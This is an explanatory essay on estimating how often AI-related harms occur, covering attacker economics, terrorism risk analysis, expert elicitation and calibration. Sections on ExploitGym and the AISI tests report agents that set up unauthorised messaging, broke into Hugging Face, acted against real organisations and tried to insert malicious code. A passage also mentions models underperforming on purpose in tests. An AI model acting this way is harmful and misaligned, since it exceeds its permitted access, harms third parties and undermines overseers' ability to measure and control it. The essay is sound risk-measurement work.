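*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The mix of uses can shift considerably within a year. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports from the same research that the share for seeking information had nearly doubled, to 24%. Over 70% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

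If a harm arises only in non-work use, this shift alone would raise its rate per message by about a third. If it arises only when people seek information, its rate would nearly double. The number of harms would grow further if total use also grew.

What people used Claude for changed noticeably in three months. The ten most common work tasks made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025, according to the January Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), and 19% in February 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The February sample came three months after the release of one major model and coincided with the release of another (Anthropic, 2026, *Learning curves*). But coding was also moving from Claude.ai to other Anthropic products at the time, so the figures don't show how much of the change was due to the new models.

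Changes of this size make worst-case bounds on the frequency of harm too high to be useful. Such a bound is never lower than the share of traffic that has changed. If the share of use unrelated to work rises by 17 percentage points, the bound stays above 17% however many tests the developer has run.

The actual effect is usually much smaller, because a model rarely fails on all the new inputs. In OpenAI's replays, changed inputs made estimates wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, but those categories were fairly common kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chats. Topic statistics would not show a tenfold rise in something as rare as the badly phrased dose questions in the earlier example.

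Developers can follow these changes closely after release. For its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) collected enough data to track usage by the hour. Such tracking helps only with the kinds of use that someone has thought to count.

### When an attack starts to pay

Attackers who want money have a reason to react sharply to small changes in how often a model helps them. An attack might cost $150 to try and bring in $10,000 if it works. If the model gives the necessary help 1% of the time, an attempt brings in $100 on average, a loss of $50. At 2%, it brings in $200, a profit of $50. If all attackers face the same costs and payoffs, a rise from 1% to 2% takes the number of attempts from zero to as many as they can make.

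In general, an attack that is worth $v$ and costs $c$ pays when its success rate $r$ satisfies

$$r > \frac{c}{v}$$

which in this example is 1.5%. A developer could easily fail to notice that a model has crossed this line. A test of 300 attempts would produce 3 successes on average at a success rate of 1% and 6 at 2%, but even at 1% it has about an 8% chance of producing 6 or more. Past traffic is no help either, because nobody was making the attempt when it didn't pay. A replay would contain few such requests or none.

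Real attackers have different costs and skills, so attempts usually rise more gradually. Suppose their costs are spread evenly between $50 and $250. At a success rate of 1%, the attack is profitable for the quarter of attackers whose costs are below $100. At 2%, it is profitable for the three-quarters whose costs are below $200. There are three times as many attempts, each twice as likely to succeed, so the number of successful attacks rises sixfold.

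By the same arithmetic, halving the success rate from 2% to 1% would cut successful attacks by five-sixths rather than half, because attackers would also make fewer attempts. A developer can also make attempts more expensive. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of getting caught, and getting caught costs the attacker $10,000, the average cost of an attempt rises by $100 and the attack pays only if its success rate is above 2.5%. A tool that cuts the cost of preparing an attempt from $150 to $50 has the opposite effect, lowering the break-even success rate from 1.5% to 0.5%.

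The calculation works best for fraud and extortion, where analysts can estimate both the gain and the cost. It is much less useful for predicting what people who attack out of ideology or curiosity will do, because they may keep trying even when they lose money.

### When attackers learn a better route

The frequency can also rise without any change in the model or in the number of attempts. Suppose 95% of attackers use a route that works 1% of the time, while 5% have found one that works 20% of the time. The measured success rate is

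$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%$$

If everyone learns of the better route, the rate rises to 20%, about ten times as high. The developer's original measurement was correct for the mix of attackers at the time.

At the prices above, this mix is unlikely to last. Attackers using the weaker route lose an average of $50 per attempt, while those using the better route make $1,850. Those losing money have a strong incentive to switch or give up, and the profits will attract new attackers, so the number of successful attacks could rise by much more than a factor of ten.

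Attackers who know both routes can soon tell which is better. Ten tries on the better route have an 89% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% on the weaker one. Finding the better route may be hard, but only one attacker has to find it, and that attacker can then publish or sell it.

A developer in this position learns more from separate figures for each route than from the overall success rate. If the share of attackers on the better route rises from 5% to 10%, the overall rate rises from 1.95% to 2.9%, which might look like noise or a slightly worse model. A developer who tracks the share separately would see it double, which is a clear warning. The success rate on the most successful known route is also a better guide to the future than the average, though attackers may find one the developer doesn't know about.

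OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for misuse such as fraud and hacking. Like incident databases, these reports cover only the cases someone found, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. A developer could estimate the share it catches by planting test accounts that imitate misusers. If its monitors catch 30 of 100 test accounts, then 100 bans of real accounts suggest about 330 misusers. But real attackers can read the threat reports and change their behaviour, and the test accounts then imitate them poorly.

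### The objection from terrorism risk analysis

Terrorism analysts have long argued about whether anyone can assign a fixed probability to an attack. The US Department of Homeland Security has used versions of a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat) by the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it would do (consequence). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such formulas can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most.

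Attackers choose when to attack, so threat and vulnerability aren't independent. Suppose a target is perfectly guarded on half of all days and unguarded on the other half, when an attack would succeed 80% of the time. Its average vulnerability is 40%. If an attacker strikes on half of all days, the formula multiplies 50% by 40% and gives a 20% chance of a successful attack per day. But if the attacker strikes on exactly the unguarded days, attacks succeed on 40% of all days.

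Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that an estimate can change the risk it describes. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacks ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who doesn't know what will work, copies the attack that the experts think is most likely to succeed. Whichever attack they rank first then happens, even if they chose it at random.

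Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who must choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. The table gives the attack probabilities from their example, with the expected deaths that follow from their figures:

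| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who ignores the attacker's research will predict attack B with certainty and recommend defending only against B. That choice is right in the top row but bad in the others. Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions, which limit the expected loss across all attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. Here the robust decision is to defend against both attacks, which keeps expected deaths from exceeding 144,000.

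An attacker can try hundreds of prompts on an AI model before using one to cause harm, and will know which ones work. A developer who multiplies the average success rate of prompts by the number of attackers will therefore underestimate the harm, even if both figures are correct.

Probabilities can still be useful against an intelligent opponent. If the defender in this example considers the three rows equally likely, the expected number of deaths is 194,000 from defending only B and 136,000 from defending both, so ordinary expected-value reasoning also recommends defending both. The mistake was to leave out what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this with decision trees or game trees, but they warn in their reply to critics that asking intelligence analysts to allow for the attacker's knowledge may do more harm than good when the attacker knows things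 that the analysts don't.

### What still limits the estimate

Cox proposed a two-level model instead, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. For each available defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response. The defender then picks the defence for which that response does the least damage.

For example, suppose a model has two weak points. Without monitoring, attacks on the first succeed 20% of the time and attacks on the second succeed 10% of the time. The developer can divide its monitoring between them, and the success rate at each falls in proportion to its share of the monitoring, reaching zero if it gets all of it. If all of last month's attackers used the first weak point, a developer who assumes they will keep doing so will put all the monitoring there and predict a success rate of zero. The attackers will switch to the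 second and succeed 10% of the time. If the developer puts two-thirds of the monitoring on the first weak point and one-third on the second, attacks on either succeed 6.7% of the time, and attackers gain nothing by switching.

The 6.7% forecast accounts for how attackers react. It holds as long as the developer knows every route they could use and how well monitoring works on each. An attacker with a third route could still do better, so the game model replaces uncertainty about attackers' choices with uncertainty about which routes exist.

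Deterrence can also help the analyst narrow the estimate, since some attackers give up if they expect to fail. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker learns in 28% of cases that neither attack would work, and makes no attempt. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders can reduce the threat of attack, unlike the threat of an earthquake, by revealing credible information about their countermeasures.

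Observed attack rates also make some estimates hard to defend. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes an analysis which found that deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 per person, so the existing risk was about 1 in 3.5 million. An analyst who claimed a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have to explain why the record understated it so much.

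Such a record is less useful when it is short or conditions have changed. RMS, which sells catastrophe models to insurers, notes that people commonly attribute insurers' caution about terrorism to its short history compared with hurricanes and earthquakes. The record for AI misuse is even shorter, and each new model can make previously unprofitable attacks profitable. In the example with the $10,000 attack, the developer could learn nothing about the first month at a 2% success rate from ten quiet years at 1%. For harms without a useful record, risk modellers often have to ask experts how many attempts to expect.

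### Agents in situations nobody had planned

Agents can change their own inputs and, as a large group of them did in July 2026, one another's. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some of them found a way to exchange messages and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These details come from a technical report by OpenAI and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

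About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR doesn't give the exact number of agents that OpenAI launched. The share that joined the attack would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.9% if it launched 80,000.

Neither figure is much use for predicting how often such an attack would happen again, because the agents influenced one another. The share of agents on the board that took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. If the agents had acted independently, 700 out of 20,000 would give a precise estimate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval of 3.2% to 3.8%. Since they didn't, the 700 are closer to a single event, and repeating the test might produce no attack or another one with hundreds of participants.

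Small tests can easily miss failures that spread from one agent to others. Suppose one agent in 20,000 starts a message board when none exists, and hundreds of others join once it does. A test with 1,000 agents has a 5% chance of including an agent that starts one, while a run of 40,000 agents has an 86% chance. If the agents can't reach one another, even a very large test would show only the one in 20,000 that starts a board, not the hundreds that would join it.

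OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents. The figures support the claim that impossible tasks played a role. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, and some had budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products.

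The claim that the combination is rare has less support. Agents had already set up a message board in May, during training. OpenAI unintentionally erased it on 6 July, when it rebuilt the software the agents were using to communicate. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon. Their return to messaging suggests the behaviour was likely once the conditions were in place, but it isn't fully independent evidence, because the main model had trained while the earlier board existed and may have learned the habit there.

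Of those conditions, impossible tasks probably arise often in ordinary use. One of the May episodes began with a spreadsheet task whose links the agent couldn't open, and office workers probably send each other broken links every day. Large numbers of agents that can reach a shared system are rarer, but may become more common as companies adopt agents.

Safeguards lower the rate in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its products could reduce a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is encouraging, but it may be weak evidence about different failures because OpenAI designed the test with the incident in mind. Even a 100-fold reduction per task would leave the number of incidents unchanged if products ran 100 times as many comparable tasks.

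The agents' beliefs also affected the frequency, much as the attacker's knowledge does in Brown and Cox's examples. According to METR, the agents soon worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had reached them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some continued for days after finding the right answer, with no gain in their scores. A tester who knew how the grader worked, and assumed that the agents did too, would have predicted that they would stop.

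According to The Decoder, METR says outside investigators would need to run automated classifiers over the training data to learn how often similar incidents happened in training. OpenAI has done some of this itself. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

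### The 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unplanned behaviour in a much smaller test the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those attempts, an agent took actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

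| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate for Mythos 5 is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The test therefore produced 19 failures if we count actions, 10 if we count runs, and little more than one if we count lines of activity.

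AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended limits. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went beyond those limits even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

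Removing the faulty runs would give a better estimate for well-designed tests but a worse one for real use, where people also give agents mistaken instructions. To estimate the frequency in real use, AISI or a developer would need to know how often agents face a hard or impossible task with open internet access and weak filters. They would then need to run many tests under those conditions and clear away whatever the agents leave behind after each test.

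## Expert estimates for harms that have never occurred

No one has yet used an AI system to kill a million people, so analysts cannot estimate how often this will happen from logs or incident records and have to ask experts instead. Some analysts ask directly for the probability of such an event. Others ask for estimates of its parts, such as the number of people who would attempt an attack and the share of attempts that would succeed, because experts may know more about these than about the overall probability.

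### Breaking an attack into factors

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for doing this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the expected damage per year from one type of attack as

$$A \times T \times P \times D$$

Here $A$ is the number of attackers, $T$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt. The method has six steps:

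1. Choose scenarios, each with a kind of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks there are about 560 combinations, and the analysts keep a small set that is plausible, common in past records or likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and split the chance of success into the stages an attacker must complete.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from statistics and past cases.
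4. Choose a measure of AI ability, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their figures. Risk analysts call such structured procedures expert elicitation. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

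Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to spying by states. Their fullest example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario, ten professional gangs each attack small and medium-sized businesses 200 times a year. Without AI, the estimated chances of success are:

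| Stage of the attack | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding valuable systems and files | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Controlling the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
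| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

An attack must pass every stage, so its chance of success is the product of the best estimates, or 6.4%. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, and this adds $165,000 to the average damage. The total is about $0.8 million per successful attack, and the expected damage is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

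Because ransomware is common, the researchers could compare this figure with real payments. If every known ransomware gang earned as much per member as these ten, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. An industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million.

### What the simulation found

The researchers then estimated the same factors for gangs with unrestricted access to the best AI systems of late 2025:

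| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million |
| Chance that the victim pays | 12% | 34% | 63% |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $0.19 million | $0.63 million | $1.1 million |
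| **Total damage per year** | **$8.8 million** | **$103 million** | **$1.75 billion** |

The high estimate of total damage is about 200 times the low one. For an AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks, estimated damage ranges from $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million.

The most likely total for late 2025 is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The $102 million is the product of best guesses, while the late 2025 total is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above its peak. When they compared averages, Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the expected damage in this scenario and in six of the other eight.

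The figures in the table also come from simulated experts. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists because they could not find enough people to make thousands of estimates. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, also estimated the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimates of the total increase in damage could be higher by a factor of ten or more. The 200-fold range does not include this disagreement between human and simulated experts.

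The other eight scenarios had only simulated experts. In two of them, spying by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The researchers think this is partly an artefact. The simulated experts' ranges for attackers with AI were narrower than the ranges for attackers without it, which cut off the very high values that had pulled the average up. The human experts also made odd estimates. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

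Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They published the numbers so that other experts could point out which estimates they think are wrong. This seems reasonable, because a verdict such as "significant risk" is hard to dispute in that way.

Ransomware is also an easy case because there have been thousands of past attacks. For an attack that has never occurred, such as the cyber study's example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, step 3 gives zero. Even if AI made such attacks ten times as common, the estimate would still be zero, so experts would have to guess the number of attacks directly. The models also leave out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of and rare attacks that do far more damage than usual.

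### How errors in the factors combine

Much of the uncertainty in such a product depends on whether the errors in the factors are independent. Suppose an expert's estimate of each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, which is one power of ten. If the errors are independent, some will usually be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. For bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, the combined error is

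$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2 \text{ powers of ten}$$

or a factor of 100 either way. If the errors all go in the same direction, they add up to four powers of ten, a factor of 10,000 either way.

The ransomware estimate shows the same effect. The damage would be about $350,000 a year if every factor in the table were at its low value, and about $13 billion if every factor were at its high value. The high figure is more than 37,000 times the low one, compared with 200 times in the simulation.

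Dependence can change the average too, as in Cox's example of an attacker who strikes on exactly the days when a target is unguarded.

The SaferAI models account for some of the dependence between factors. The experts estimate the chance that an attack passes each stage given that it passed the one before, so multiplying these probabilities is valid even if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. The simulation also takes all its values from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. But it draws each factor independently within that expert's ranges.

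Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the effect of the success rate on the number of attackers. They also describe a common cause that could affect every factor. If testers underestimate what an AI can do, perhaps because it deliberately performs badly in tests, the estimates of attackers, attempts and success will all be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than anything else in a model that included it. The true uncertainty for AI is therefore probably wider than in the simulation, though perfectly correlated errors would be an extreme case.

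### Bands instead of exact figures

When estimates are this uncertain, analysts can give a band rather than a number. Engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment to trace how failures in a nuclear power plant could lead to an accident and how likely each route is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Murray and colleagues describe their version, analysts place each scenario in a matrix with ten risk levels, according to its severity and a likelihood band that spans orders of magnitude. They suggest calculating the likelihood from three probabilities:

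$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

For example, if these are 50%, 1% and 10%, the result is 1 in 2,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Changing the first figure to 40% or 60% leaves the result in the same band, so analysts don't need to argue over differences that small. But if the chance of misuse could be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, a range that spans three bands.

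### The panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly for the probability of harm. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

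The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

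The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards. With safeguards it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all of them. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
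| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The intervals look narrow beside the 200-fold range for ransomware, but they measure only how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that the whole panel is too worried or not worried enough.

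The panel may have been more worried than other specialists would be. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and 20% of the invitees whom the researchers could track completed the survey. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that concern them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

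The definition of catastrophe also matters a great deal. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify, so two experts could both answer 15% for cyberattacks while one had deaths in mind and the other had bank losses. The financial threshold is much easier to meet, because $100 billion divided by a million deaths is $100,000 per death, far less than governments usually spend to prevent one. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that each year.

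The researchers did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen, and the 24 answers can't be added up to find out because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed weapon could count under several of them. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure.

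Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their own highest figure in the table is more than 60 times the top of that range. The tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. No one knows how much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions and how much from disagreement about the danger.

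Grouping the estimates into tenfold bands would put at least 18 of the 24 risks in the same band, from 10% to 100%. This would hide most of the differences within the panel's answers but still show the gap between the panel and the tournaments.

### How earlier predictions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of these tournaments in 2022 and has since checked the short-range forecasts. The participants included specialists and superforecasters (people with very good records at predicting events such as elections and wars). Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the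 specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

This is a poor result, but anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four questions wrong, so it's closer to one mistake than to four. The questions were also about ability rather than harm, and someone who underestimates how quickly AI will improve may still overestimate how often people will use it to kill. The superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI specialists put it at about 3%. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results so far don't show which group to believe.

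Engineers have faced the same difficulty with new machines. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers had put it at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years before losing one.

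NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been right. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate and fits the engineers' well. With only two losses, though, the true average rate could have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The 24 safe flights before it could not have shown whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was right, even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79% chance under the engineers' estimate and was almost certain under the managers'.

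### The case that no calibrated frequency exists

The shuttle at least flew often enough to reveal its failure rate. A sceptic can argue that nobody will ever have a calibrated frequency for an AI catastrophe, from three premises:

- Calibration requires many cases that someone can check.
- A harm that has never occurred provides none.
- Some of the events that could cause catastrophe are impossible to list in advance, so no one can give them a probability.

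The Delphi study shows how much checking forecasts depends on having many cases. Its forecasts run until September 2030 and could be checked then. Suppose no catastrophe has happened by that date. If the 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of no catastrophe was 15%, so this outcome would be mild evidence that the panel was too worried. If the risks mostly rise and fall together, that chance could have been nearly 80%, and the same outcome would show very little. If governments add safeguards in the meantime, nobody will learn what would have happened without them.

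Lower probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the 24 risks a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. Five years without a catastrophe provide 120 risk-years, which by the rule of three show only that the average rate is below about 2.5% a year. This bound is 25 times the forecaster's figure, and it assumes that the risks are independent.

Calibration can be measured across predictions of different events, so a forecaster's good record is some reason to trust their estimate for a harm that has never occurred. It is a weaker reason when the new question is unlike the earlier ones, because skill on questions that can be checked may not carry over. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on other subjects, did worse than specialists on questions about AI progress.

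### Checking the parts of an estimate

Researchers can test the steps that lead to a catastrophe even if the catastrophe has never occurred. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before controlled trials that compare people's performance with and without AI help. They also suggest checking their models against data from security companies. For example, one of their ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. They think security companies would notice a rise of that size. If it didn't appear, the model would need revision.

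In the example with four factors, each uncertain by a factor of ten, measuring three of them exactly would cut the combined uncertainty from a factor of 100 to a factor of ten, if the errors are independent. But the remaining factor is often one that nobody can measure. Righetti (2025), whose work the methodology paper describes, estimated how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI enabled 10 percentage points more science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Researchers can run trials to measure how much AI improves people's laboratory skills, but not to find out how many people want to start an epidemic.

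AI systems and attackers' methods change at the same time, so if attacks rise, it's hard to tell which AI system caused the increase, or whether any did.

Records of near misses also provide evidence. The malicious code that a human reviewer stopped in AISI's tests harmed nobody, but the attempt was still evidence about the danger. The frequency of disasters equals the combined frequency of near misses and disasters multiplied by the share of these events that become disasters, but that share is difficult to estimate.

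Suppose there are 30 near misses a year for three years and no disasters. By the rule of three, at most about 1 in 30 near misses becomes a disaster, which gives an upper bound of one disaster a year. Three years without a disaster would give the same bound even if the near misses were ignored. Near misses tighten the estimate only when combined with separate evidence about the last safeguard. If tests show that reviewers catch 99 out of 100 pieces of malicious code, the estimate falls to 0.3 disasters a year.

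People can also misinterpret near misses. On several flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets without destroying the vehicle. NASA managers took this as a sign that the seals had a margin of safety, but seals of the same kind failed in 1986 and caused the accident.

A new kind of catastrophe has no past cases to study, but analysts can still check parts of the estimate, sometimes quite well. The final number is at least as uncertain as the parts they can't check.

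### Events that nobody can list

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI involves two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, described by the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. In the second, which John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, people can't even list the events.

They contrast AI with medicine. A company testing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does. Doctors took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. AI analysts have no similar list of known harms to start from.

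A simple insurance model shows why this matters. The total loss up to time $t$ is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of events so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$. To use the model, an insurer needs a rate for the events and a probability distribution for the losses. Carpenter and colleagues point out that no one can specify the losses without some idea of what could go wrong. People also tend to assume that the worst event in the past is about the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

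An analyst can give an event a probability without listing every way it might happen, provided the event is defined by its result, as in "AI causes more than a million deaths before 2031". The Delphi study partly defines catastrophe this way. Where an analyst does list causes, Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category covers the scenarios nobody has thought of. Radical uncertainty therefore doesn't prevent experts from stating a probability, but it does make the probability hard to support, because an expert who can't describe most of the routes to a disaster has little to base a figure on.

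Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would repeat this regularly, so that more catastrophes are imagined before they happen. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that, under certain assumptions about costs, this gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. The process could also calm exaggerated fears, since underwriters may give a frightening story a very low probability once its details are written down.

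One example is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. The scenario specifies a street corner in Atlanta, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a stated quantity of radioactive caesium, and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. These details make the losses much easier to calculate.

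But the passage that the paper quotes is only about how much the attack would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers can calculate the cost from their own policies, though they would have no more evidence about the probability than anyone else. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to estimate severity and find overlooked dangers than as a way to estimate frequencies. However many scenarios the first group writes, nobody can tell what share of the total danger is still missing.

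### Ranges of probability

Some statisticians respond to weak evidence by giving a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure, an approach called imprecise probability. If they put the chance of a disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year, they mean that the evidence doesn't favour any value in between. An analyst who instead spread their belief evenly over the range would get an average of about 1 in 200, which could make the evidence look much better than it is.

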